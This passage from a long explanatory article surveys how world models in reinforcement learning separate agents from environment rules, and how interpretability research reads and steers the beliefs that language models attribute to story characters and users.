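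A separate model of the guard could predict his codes from what he has seen and what he wants. Replacing him would then mean replacing only that model. This would work only if each code meant the same action for both guards and the forward model had not learned the first guard's habits. A good test would be to train the system on one guard who always turns left at the junction, then give it the code for turning right. If the predicted guard still goes left, the forward model has learned his habit as a fixed rule of the environment.

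## What happens when the split is built into reinforcement-learning agents?

A reinforcement-learning agent has a record of its own actions, which a video model lacks. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the results of its actions. It then uses those predictions in place of the real environment, either to practise or to compare plans. Dreamer, a well-known series of such systems, practises in imagined futures. A planner might instead predict the outcomes of 300 random action sequences, keep the best 30, generate similar ones and repeat.

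Engineers have split the world models of reinforcement-learning agents in at least three ways. They have separated what the agent controls from what it doesn't, the agent from everything else, and other agents' choices from the rules that turn choices into outcomes. Only the last resembles the split between people and their environment, but the first two are more common in work on robots and driving.

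### What the agent controls

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, built the following split into a version of Dreamer:

- Controlled part: c′ ~ P(c′ | c, a)
- Uncontrolled part: u′ ~ P(u′ | u)

One branch of the network receives the agent's action a and predicts c. Another predicts u without receiving the action, and a third stores the parts of the scene that never change. A small extra network must infer the action from two successive values of c, which it can do only if c contains what the action changed.

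The uncontrolled part is sometimes a distraction. When Pan and colleagues put simulated robots in front of moving videos, the agent ignored it. A walking robot scored 911 with this agent and 655 with DreamerV2, which has no such split. But in a driving simulator, the uncontrolled part contains the other vehicles, so the agent looks at their predicted movements over the next few steps before it acts.

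Sometimes the split didn't form, and the branch that received the action learned everything while the other learned almost nothing. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by feeding both branches opposite actions from the same state. Training rewarded the controlled branch for predicting different results and penalised the uncontrolled branch for doing so. On a simulated motorway with 30 other vehicles, the new system, Iso-Dream++, earned an average return of about 60. DreamerV2 earned 10, and Denoised-MDP, which also separates what the agent can control from what it can't, earned 25.

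Iso-Dream++ also changed the formula, because other drivers react to the agent:

u′ ~ P(u′ | u, w·c)

Here w is a learned switch that is 1 when the agent's state seems likely to affect the other vehicles and 0 otherwise. With the switch, the agent overtook the vehicle in front, whereas without it the agent tended to stay behind because the model failed to predict that other drivers would brake when the agent changed lanes. But the system uses the switch only for the first imagined step, and after that it predicts the traffic independently of the agent.

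The agent therefore has some control over other drivers, and many things it can't control have no mind. In the robot videos, the uncontrolled branch learned the motion of waves and flames. On the motorway, it learned the other vehicles, while the controlled branch learned mostly mountains and trees, because the camera was on the agent's car and steering moved the whole view. The split separated the drivers from the scenery only because of where the camera was, and it would have grouped rain with the drivers.

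### What would have happened anyway

Separate branches are awkward when the agent and something else move the same object, as when a robot pushes a block that is already sliding down a slope. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, divide the movement instead of the objects. If z is the network's description of the scene, then

- World effect = E[z′ | history, a = 0] − z
- Action effect = (z′ − z) − world effect

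The world effect is what would happen on average if the agent did nothing. The action effect is the rest, including any interaction between the push and the slide.

During training, the network produces a second output alongside its usual prediction. This output is trained to stay the same when the agent's action is replaced with one from another example, but to differ from scene to scene. Training also penalizes overlap between this output and the rest of the prediction. The extra output is discarded after training, so the finished model plans exactly as before.

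LeWorldModel, which has no such training, pushed a block to its target in 94 per cent of attempts on a flat table but only 32 per cent on a tilted one. Its tilted-table success rate was 30 per cent after examples in which the robot did nothing were added to make up 30 per cent of the training data. The new training raised the rate to 44 per cent. It also improved results for an arm working against gravity (60 to 70.7 per cent) and for navigation through a steady drift (60 to 76.7 per cent). When the table tilted in directions absent from training, the model with the new training succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for LeWorldModel.

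These gains don't establish that the extra output represents gravity. Varying the action changed the extra output at most about 1 per cent as much as it changed the full prediction, so the output ignores the action. But neither training penalty compares the output with what actually happens when the agent does nothing.

Even a perfect version of this split would divide the guard's behavior between the world effect and the action effect. The world effect would include anything he does when the AI doesn't knock, such as getting up to make tea, along with gravity, while his answer to a knock would belong to the action effect, along with the sound of the knock. Replacing the guard would therefore require changing both effects.

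### Separating the agent from traffic that never reacts

In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used simulations to get data that ordinary footage can't provide. For each scene, they created four paths for the agent and four for the other moving objects, then rendered all 16 combinations. Their system, FactorWorld, learns one code for the agent and another for the other objects. Training penalises the agent's code for changing when only the other objects have changed, and vice versa. Each code must also predict the position and movement of what it represents, because otherwise a code that never changed would incur no penalty.

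A code's score is how much it changed with the wrong factor divided by how much it changed with the right one, so a perfect code would score 0. In a grid with one moving ball, the ball code's score fell from 1.21 to 0.15. The traffic codes' scores in two driving simulators stayed much higher, falling from 30.6 to 10.7 in one and from 7.4 to 6.5 in the other. These codes were still far more sensitive to the agent's own car than to the traffic they were meant to describe.

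Planning improved only a little. Success in the grid rose from 78.8 to 82.4 per cent when the planner used the codes in addition to the full description of the scene. Success in the driving simulators was already at least 97 per cent and hardly changed.

The method also depends on the other vehicles not reacting to the agent. In both simulators, the traffic follows preset controls, so the researchers can keep its path fixed while they vary the agent's. A human driver would brake when the agent cut in, so the two recordings would differ in both factors. Researchers could fix the driver's goals and habits instead, but then they would need a model of the driver.

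### Everything that can affect the agent

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use the same formula as the original Iso-Dream:

P(c′, u′ | c, u, a) = P(c′ | c, a) P(u′ | u)

But they separate c from u differently. Their c, the "control-endogenous" state, includes what the agent can control, such as an object a robot arm can move, and what affects that control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. Only things that can never interact with the agent belong in u. On a divided motorway, for example, the agent doesn't need to represent the cars on the far side.

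Their algorithm, AC-State, finds c without predicting images. It trains a network to take the current observation and one from several steps later, and identify the first action the agent took between them. The network can store only a limited amount of information, and the cars on the far side don't help with this task, so training favors leaving them out. Lamb and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the learned representation contains everything needed for control and nothing else.

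By this definition, a guard who can open the door belongs in c with the latch, while a guard in a distant building belongs in u with the flicker of the corridor lights. The split depends on whether someone can affect the agent, not on whether they have a mind. The proof also assumes that c changes deterministically. A guard who helps on eight knocks out of ten breaks that assumption, unless the state includes whatever determines his choice each time.

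### A car and everything around it

In *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022), the cut runs around the agent's own body:

- The agent's car: e′ = f(e, a)
- Everything else: w′ ~ P(w′ | w, e′)

The car's state e consists of its position, direction and speed. The function f consists of a few equations, so it doesn't need to be learned. For instance, the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration times a tenth of a second. These equations hold until the car hits something. A neural network predicts w, a view from above of the lanes and the other vehicles. Predicting w is much harder because other drivers might do several different things.

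Sobal and colleagues also tried removing the remaining link, so that w′ ~ P(w′ | w). The planner can then predict the traffic once and test many plans against the same prediction. But the predicted traffic no longer reacts to the agent's car, so another car may eventually drive through it. The researchers therefore kept the predictions short.

The table shows the percentage of test drives that failed. The researchers used traffic from real motorway recordings, then simulated traffic controlled by two policies they had trained. The ranges cover those two policies.

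| World model | How the agent chooses | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for everything | learned policy | 25.2 | 5.7–9.5 |
| Equations for the agent's car | learned policy | 15.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Equations for the agent's car | planning | 25.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| Equations, and traffic unaware of the agent | planning | 13.2 | 1.5–1.7 |

Using equations for the agent's car clearly helped the learned policy. The model in which traffic is unaware of the agent's car did best on the recordings, where the other cars can't react. More surprisingly, it also beat the other planner when tested in reactive traffic. However, it used a different cost function, which let the planner compute directly how moving the car would change the cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring reactions.

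This split puts every other driver in w, along with the lane markings. A researcher could weaken the brakes on the agent's car by editing f, but the model has no separate component for representing that the driver behind is looking at his phone.

### Other players' choices and the rules of the game

NashDreamer comes closest to the factored model of the guard. Holeček and Lisý designed it for two-player games with hidden information, where an agent that sees only its own moves can mistake its opponent's habits for the rules. Its central model therefore receives both players' moves, a and h:

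- Rules: s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, h)
- What the opponent knows: i′ = f(i, h, o)
- The opponent's next move: h′ ~ π(h′ | i′)

The agent has its own versions of the second and third lines. Each player's i is a running summary of what that player has seen and done, and o is the player's latest observation. In an imagined game, the central model predicts what each player sees, both summaries update, both policies choose moves, and the central model computes the result. The imagined players act on the predicted observations, whereas an ordinary Dreamer predicts observations only for training.

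The summary i takes the place of the guard's belief b. A hidden card can't influence a player's move until that player has seen some evidence of it. But i is a memory of accurate observations, so although it can be incomplete, it doesn't contain anything like a mistaken belief about who is at the door. There is also no variable for goals, because one player always wins what the other loses.

Holeček and Lisý ran two existing learning algorithms, RNaD and MMD, with and without the world model. They measured exploitability, which is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other. A low score means that an unfamiliar opponent has little to exploit.

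| Game | Effect of adding the world model |
|---|---|
| Goofspiel with 5 cards | RNaD played about as well in the end, after far fewer real moves |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | RNaD matched its usual final score with about a quarter of the real moves |
| Goofspiel with 13 cards | exploitability fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for RNaD and rose from 0.73 to 0.76 for MMD |
| Battleship on a 5×5 grid | exploitability fell from 1.02 to 0.82 for MMD and rose from 1.16 to 1.17 for RNaD |
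| Leduc Poker | play got worse with the standard settings |

In each of the two larger games, the world model helped one algorithm and made little difference to the other. The scores are estimates from a limited search for the best response, and they varied considerably between training runs. In 5-card Goofspiel, training again on stored games helped RNaD about as much as the world model did. These comparisons test whether having a world model helps. The evidence for giving it both players' moves comes mainly from the altered rock-paper-scissors test, where a model that saw only one player's moves never learned the payoffs.

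### Why the poker model dealt the wrong cards

In Leduc Poker, the difficulty came from the rules rather than the opponent. The world model couldn't properly distinguish the possible outcomes of the first deal, leaving the players' private cards uncertain.

Holeček and Lisý trace this to a training penalty that Dreamer also uses. At each step, the network estimates the hidden state before and after it sees the new observation, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two estimates. This keeps the state predictable. But no model can predict a random deal, so even a perfect one is penalized. With the standard settings, its average penalty is 1.1 times the entropy of the chance event. For 30 equally likely deals, that would be 1.1 × ln 30, or about 3.7.

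A model that ignores the deal makes the same estimate both times and incurs no penalty. It predicts the players' observations less accurately, but training still favours this worse model if the extra error adds less than 3.7 to the total loss. Weakening the penalties brought performance close to that of RNaD with stored games, although the model still sometimes dealt two identical private cards. Preventing the penalty from influencing the second estimate gave the worst results, because the network's representation then drifted during training.

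The problem should mainly affect games in which chance has many distinct outcomes that decide who wins. It is less of a risk when chance has only two outcomes, such as a latch that either sticks or doesn't. Still, the example shows that a model can get the rules wrong even when it has the right inputs for separating players from rules.

### Predicting teammates

A central model that takes in every agent's information needs more computation as the number of agents grows. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) instead describes a world model that all agents share but which follows one agent at a time. A separate module predicts what that agent's teammates will do, and the agent uses the prediction when it chooses its own action. The system, MATWM, learned near-optimal play with as few as 50,000 real interactions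 on benchmarks that include battles in the video game StarCraft. An earlier multi-agent world model, MBVD, often needed more than a million interactions to reach performance that newer models reach in under 100,000.

The teammate predictor looks like a human component, but it isn't one in the sense of the guard's formula. If z describes what the agent observes, the shared model predicts

z′ ~ P(z′ | past z, past a)

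where a is the agent's own action. The teammates' actions don't appear, so the model has to absorb their habits into its picture of how the world works. Deihim and colleagues train it mostly on recent experience for this reason, since the habits change as the teammates learn. Replacing the teammate predictor would change what the agent expects its teammates to do, but the shared model would go on predicting the results of the old teammates' behaviour.

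### What is worth predicting about an opponent?

The human component in the guard's formula outputs an action, but other predictions may be more useful to an agent. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with four predictors. These predict the opponents' next actions, what the opponents can currently see, a future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learned how much weight to give each one.

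The best mixture depended on the game. Each predictor generally contributed between 10 and 45 per cent of the total. None contributed the most in all four games, though the predictor of future rewards did in two. In a simplified form of poker, where the main problem is to guess the opponent's hidden card, more weight went to predicting the future state and what the opponent could see. Each predictor did badly in at least one game when the agent relied on it alone. Every method did worse against opponents that were absent from training, but the mixture generally matched or beat the alternatives.

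Predicting rewards is useful to an agent, but it complicates factoring. The agent's reward depends on both the opponent and the rules, so a reward predictor combines them, much as a joint predictor of the door combines the guard and the latch. If the agent needs only this combination, training for reward does little to keep the two separate.

### Has anyone replaced the players and kept the rules?

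The ways of splitting the model differ in how much researchers must know about other agents. To separate what an agent controls, Iso-Dream and DWM need only the video and the agent's own actions, though Pan and colleagues also had to choose a different network structure for each kind of task. FactorWorld needs crossed simulations with labels for position and movement. Holeček and Lisý need every player's moves and observations during training, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues need the opponents' actions and observations. Once trained, both systems can play without that private information. The information is easy to record in a game, but for a human guard, researchers would have to track everything he sees and does.

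Replacing a player while keeping the rules would be direct evidence that the human component is replaceable. Several of these experiments come close. Pan and colleagues did roughly the reverse with Iso-Dream++. They trained it on daytime driving, then reused its branch for other vehicles when they trained it to drive at night. This helped much more than reusing all of DreamerV2. But they kept training the branch at night, and it included the vehicles' motion as well as their drivers' choices.

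In NashDreamer, the players change throughout training. The world model stays frozen during each round of imagined practice while RNaD, or MMD in its place, improves the policies. But the model keeps learning from real games between rounds, so it can adjust to the new policies. The exploitability scores also measure how well the final policies play, not how accurately the model predicts games between players absent from its training data.

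None of these experiments freezes the learned rules, inserts a model of an unfamiliar player and checks the predictions against real games. NashDreamer's design would allow this test. Researchers could train the system on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, stop all learning, and insert the policy of an opponent who prefers openings that were rare in the training games. If the predicted observations and results matched real games against that opponent, the learned rules would also hold for the new player. Errors concentrated after the unusual openings would mean that the model had learned the rules only for the moves its old players preferred.

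## Can another person's beliefs be read and changed inside a language model?

Ordinary language models are trained to continue text, without a purpose-built component for modeling people. But much of that text describes people who don't know what the reader knows. To continue such a story well, a model has to predict what a character will say or do from what the character believes, even after the story has shown the belief to be wrong. Researchers have looked for representations of these beliefs inside language models and tried to change them.

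### Noor and the oat milk

Most of this research uses false-belief tasks, with stories like those Saxe and Kanwisher gave people in a scanner. In one story from BigToM, a collection that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. The question is what Noor believes the pitcher contains. The correct answer is almond milk in the version where she sees the swap and oat milk in the version where she doesn't.

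A model can get both answers right without representing anything about Noor. It could, for example, name the first milk in the story whenever the words "does not see" appear. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found signs that small models use shortcuts. In their stories, two people paint a cup different colours, and an observer sees only one of them paint. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right 87 per cent of the time about which colour the observer would believe the cup to be. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter she saw had gone first or last, which suggests that it often repeated the last colour mentioned. In a harder test, about what one person thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94 per cent when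 the story mentioned one colour and 28 per cent when it mentioned two.

Larger models once had similar problems. Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories made language models fail, and Melanie Sclar and colleagues found more failures in 2025 using stories designed to be difficult. Those results are weak evidence about current models. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed Steele and colleagues' painting test whichever painter went last, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, made no mistakes.

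Games provide a different kind of test, because the model has to act on its predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against an algorithm whose depth of reasoning about its opponent varied between rounds. For the models, neutral letters replaced the names of the moves. GPT-5 adapted to each depth and did better than the human players. But the researchers inferred strategies from the players' choices, and point out that identical choices can come from different processes. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it represents beliefs separately from facts.

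### Reading what Noor believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. Each statement has one label for whether Noor would agree with it and another for whether it is true.

| | "It contains almond milk" | "It contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Noor agrees; true | Noor disagrees; false |
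| Noor doesn't see the swap | Noor disagrees; true | Noor agrees; false |

They trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which are the parts of the model that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would agree, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Those probes can't have been detecting only the facts, because Noor's view matches the facts in just half of the table.

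*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for the facts soon approached 100 per cent accuracy in most models. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80 per cent in Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent in Pythia-12B. The belief probes also did worse after small changes to the prompt, such as ten random tokens before the statement or a note that the statement referred to the end of the story, while the fact probes remained accurate. A fuller version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), added a check with shuffled labels. The probes then did no better than chance, so they had not just memorised their examples.

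The comparison may exaggerate how much better models represent facts than beliefs. The truth of each statement is the same in both rows of the table, so a probe for the facts doesn't need information about what Noor saw. Even with Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, the probe was 95 per cent accurate on the facts, which suggests that the wording made that label easy to recover. Noor's belief depends on both the statement and what she saw, so it would be harder to read even from a model that represented beliefs and facts equally well.

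### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether these activations affect the model's answers. They trained a probe to distinguish all four combinations in the table, then added its direction for "Noor agrees, but the statement is false" to the most informative heads while the model answered questions. Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method, subtracting activations for contrasting belief statements about the same stories. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after steering.

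| Model | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat (Bortoletto and colleagues) | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |

Random directions had almost no effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so the direction they found matters. But the share of stories for which DeepSeek answered both versions correctly barely changed. Steering seems to have made the model more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. Bortoletto and colleagues' method improved both kinds of answer, but it also improved answers in control stories where nothing happened to the pitcher. Part of the gain may therefore come from better answers to this type of question in general.

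Neither method gives Noor a particular belief. The researchers add the same direction whether the story is about milk or anything else, and that direction contains no information about oats or almonds. These are also early experiments, on models released in 2023. More recent work has traced how a model produces the answer, which better shows what a researcher would have to change.

### How a belief is bound and fetched

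In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but also tested a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. In their dataset, CausalToM, two characters each put something into an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains. The instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing.

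The model's answer, "coffee", seems to depend on labels for the order in which things appear:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at each character's name and each container encode its place in the order. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain copies of Carla's label and the cup's label, along with the drink's own label, "second drink". This binds the character, the container and the drink together.
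3. The final token of the prompt receives its own copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and copies back "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the right drink and copies the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half attached to the coat and the other half carried away to reclaim the coat later. This is useful because a language model processes the story before the question, when nothing yet indicates which drink the answer will require.

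The researchers tested this account with activation patching, using a second story in which Carla first fills her cup with tea and Bob then fills his bottle with something else. The question is the same, so the right answer is now "tea". They copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the final token already held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The patch had carried over the label "first drink", and in the original story the first drink was Bob's beer.

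A similar test supports the binding step. The researchers replaced the activations at the two drinks with those from a version of the story with its sentences in the opposite order. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee", even though the words in the story and the question hadn't changed.

### When one character sees another

Some of the stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee. Without that sentence, the right answer about his belief is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates two copies of a label for who can see whom, one that stays at that sentence and one that goes to the later words, including the question. Attention matches the two copies and fetches information about Carla, which lets the model answer questions about Bob's beliefs too.

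Patching again shows when this happens. The researchers took activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla and copied them into one in which he couldn't. The patch changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink in three situations:

- when they patched only the sentence about seeing, in layers 10 to 23
- when they patched only the question and answer tokens, after layer 31
- when they patched both places, from layer 10 onwards

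Between layers 24 and 31, patching just one place didn't work, presumably because the two copies no longer matched. Prakash and colleagues think the fetched information is Carla's order label, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

This patch comes closer to changing one character's belief than adding a general direction does. It gives Bob a belief he would otherwise lack, without changing the words of the story. But the test measures only the answer about Bob. Showing that the patch changed nothing else would require also asking what Carla believes and what the cup really contains. Characters in these stories can be ignorant but never mistaken, though Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs.

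### Beliefs and facts share the same directions

Steele and colleagues tested Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, with about 7 or 14 billion parameters, on stories in which a belief contradicts the facts. In one, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. The model has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They first looked for a subspace, a small set of directions in the activations, that controls the colour in the answer. Replacing the activations along those directions with ones from a story about a green cup should make the model answer "green". (They call this subspace a "value slot", which is unrelated to the slots in video models.) A subspace they found using questions about Anna's belief worked 87 to 95 per cent as well on questions about the cup's real colour. It also worked in most cases whether the story stated Anna's belief or left the model to infer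 it from what she saw.

Whether the model answered with the belief or the fact depended on other directions, at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call routers. They copied a router's activations from a question about someone's belief, in a story about a different object and colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The answer always switched to the colour Anna believed the cup was, not the colour from the other story. Beliefs and facts have separate routers, and using the wrong one produced at most 28 per cent of the effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a mismatched router hardly affected it.

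The routers show that these models can answer separately about a belief and a fact, but they aren't a separate store of beliefs. When the question is about Anna, editing the shared subspace can change what colour she supposedly believes the cup is. When the question is about the cup, the same edit changes its supposed real colour. Editing a router only changes which of two existing colours the model reports, so it doesn't give Anna a new belief either. The companion paper argues that the same arrangement serves fictional and counterfactual statements, so it may not be specific to minds.

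A probe alone would have been misleading. In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished those in the sentence about Anna's belief from those in the sentence about reality, but the subspace that controlled the answer didn't separate the two.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

Besides the characters in a story, a chatbot can model a real person, its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write conversations in which the user had a known attribute. To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and they trained the probes on the activations at the end of it. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

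Chen and colleagues also changed the model's apparent picture of the user. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered the model towards opposite values of that attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. They used both kinds of probe to build a dashboard that shows users how the chatbot seems to be classifying them and lets them correct it.

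By Li and colleagues' criteria, a user model counts as learned only if the attribute can't be predicted from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested this by training a classifier on short sequences of characters and words in the conversations, without the model's activations. The classifier was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The accuracies of all the probes that used the unfinished sentence fell within the classifier's margin of error.

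Garg proposes comparing any probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the complete input could predict:

share of possible improvement = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, other researchers trained probes for truth on sentences comparing numbers and tested them on sentences about Spanish translations. The words that help predict whether a number comparison is true don't help with translations, so the floor was 49 per cent, no better than guessing. The probes reached 97 per cent. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, that is (97 − 49) / (100 − 49), or 94 per cent, of the possible improvement. The probes for user attributes have almost no room for improvement because the wording alone already predicts those attributes so well.

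The chatbot may still have a user model. The imaginary users were written to reveal their attributes, so a model that represents those attributes might score no higher than one that only retains the wording. Chen and colleagues note that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and they take this as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the text. However, deeper layers might also combine clues from the wording into a form that a linear probe can read more easily. The steering results are stronger evidence that the directions affect what the chatbot writes, but a direction for "text about older people" could also change advice in a way that GPT-4 would recognise.

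A better test would separate the user's traits from the wording of the conversation. The classifier's accuracy fell only to between 76 and 90 per cent when it was trained on conversations by one language model and tested on conversations by another, so the new conversations would have to differ more. Researchers could train probes on older users who mention their grandchildren, then test them on older users who discuss old computers and on a 20-year-old who asks about a pension for her grandmother. If the probe recognised the 20-year-old even though the wording suggested someone older, it would be detecting something about the user and not just the topic. To test whether the chatbot uses that information, researchers could then steer the chatbot's representation of the user's age and ask for advice about both the user and the grandmother, expecting only the advice about the user to change.

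Even then, the test would cover only background facts such as age and education, not the user's beliefs or goals.

### What else changes with a belief

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows why an edit needs several checks. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A poorer user might prefer a cheaper connection, but income doesn't change an airline's timetable. The edit may have changed the chatbot's representation of the flights, or only what the chatbot told this user. Asking separately for the timetable, rather than for advice, would help distinguish these possibilities.

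The same approach would work for the guard who mistakes a stranger with a stolen badge for a colleague. After editing the activations so that he suspects a burglar, a researcher could ask the model several questions:

| Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Who does the guard think is outside? | yes |
| Will he lift the latch? | yes, he becomes less likely to |
| Who is really outside? | no |
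| Who does the receptionist think is outside? | no |
| Will the door open if he does lift the latch? | no |

Existing experiments cover parts of this list. Steele and colleagues compared questions about beliefs with questions about facts, but they didn't test whether changing a belief changes the behaviour the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues did test predicted actions. They used belief questions to find a direction in Mistral-7B, and steering the model along it raised its accuracy in predicting what mistaken characters would do from 30 to 40 per cent. For characters who knew the facts, accuracy fell from 92 to 90 per cent. So researchers can read the beliefs that these models attribute to a character, and steering can affect both those beliefs and the actions the models predict. But in none of these experiments did researchers change one person's particular belief and then ask the whole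 set of questions, so the results don't show that the belief can be edited separately.

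## Is belief tracking in language models specific to minds?

A language model asked what Noor believes is in the pitcher may have to give an answer that was true earlier but no longer is. A question about what an old photograph shows can require the same kind of answer, even though a photograph has no mind. The human brain's theory-of-mind regions respond more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. If a language model uses the same mechanism for both, it may have no separate human component to edit, and changing how it handles beliefs could also change how it handles photographs and records.

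### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three tasks, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model. In the belief task, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, its owner drives it to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph task, someone photographs the truck, and the model must say where the photograph shows it. In the third task, a short Python program creates a list called a, defines b from it, and then changes one item of a. The model must give the matching item of b.

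| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice watches the truck move |
| Photograph | taken before the move | taken after the move |
| Python | b = a.copy() | b = a |

The command b = a.copy() makes a second list, which keeps the old item when an item in a is replaced. The command b = a only gives the first list another name, so the new item appears under both names. Sahin and colleagues call a belief, photograph or copy "diverged" when it no longer matches the current state of things.

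Simply comparing a false belief with a true one would change two things at once, whether the belief has diverged and which location is the right answer. The researchers therefore used three kinds of story pair:

| What differs | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice watches a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) |
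| Answer only | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice misses a move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) |
| Both | Alice misses a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice watches a move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) |

For each pair, they copied the output of one attention head at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second. If the head signals divergence, copying its output in the top row should make the model treat Alice's belief in the second story as out of date and answer "Juniper", which is wrong in both stories. Copying the output of a head that only carried the word "Elm" would not have this effect.

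The patching score measures how far each head moves the model towards the predicted answer:

score = [L(predicted) − L(correct)] after patching − [L(predicted) − L(correct)] before patching

L is an answer's logit, the number a model assigns to a possible next word before it calculates probabilities. Suppose patching lowers the logit of "Elm" from 20 to 18 and raises that of "Juniper" from 14 to 15. The score is (15 − 18) − (14 − 20) = 3. The model would still answer "Elm", but the gap between the two logits would be 3 instead of 6.

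### One group of heads for divergence, another for the answer

When only divergence changed in the belief task, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. When only the answer changed, they were in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.26. But the sum of each head's two scores correlated at 0.97 with its score when both changed, compared with 0.83 for the divergence score alone and 0.71 for the answer score alone. This suggests that two steps combine, one that registers whether the belief is out of date and a later one that retrieves the location. Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same pattern.

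The divergence scores also correlated across tasks, at 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Shared story wording can't explain the 0.90 correlation, because the programs contain no story. But only 49 heads had a statistically significant effect in the belief task, so the correlations mostly reflect a few dozen heads. They also don't show that those heads carry the same signal in each task.

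To test that, Sahin and colleagues chose 22 divergence heads using the belief task. They calculated the average difference in each head's output between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts in one task, then used that difference as a direction to steer the model in another. The table gives the resulting shift in logits as a percentage of the shift produced by the second task's own direction.

| Direction taken from | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Code questions |
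|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

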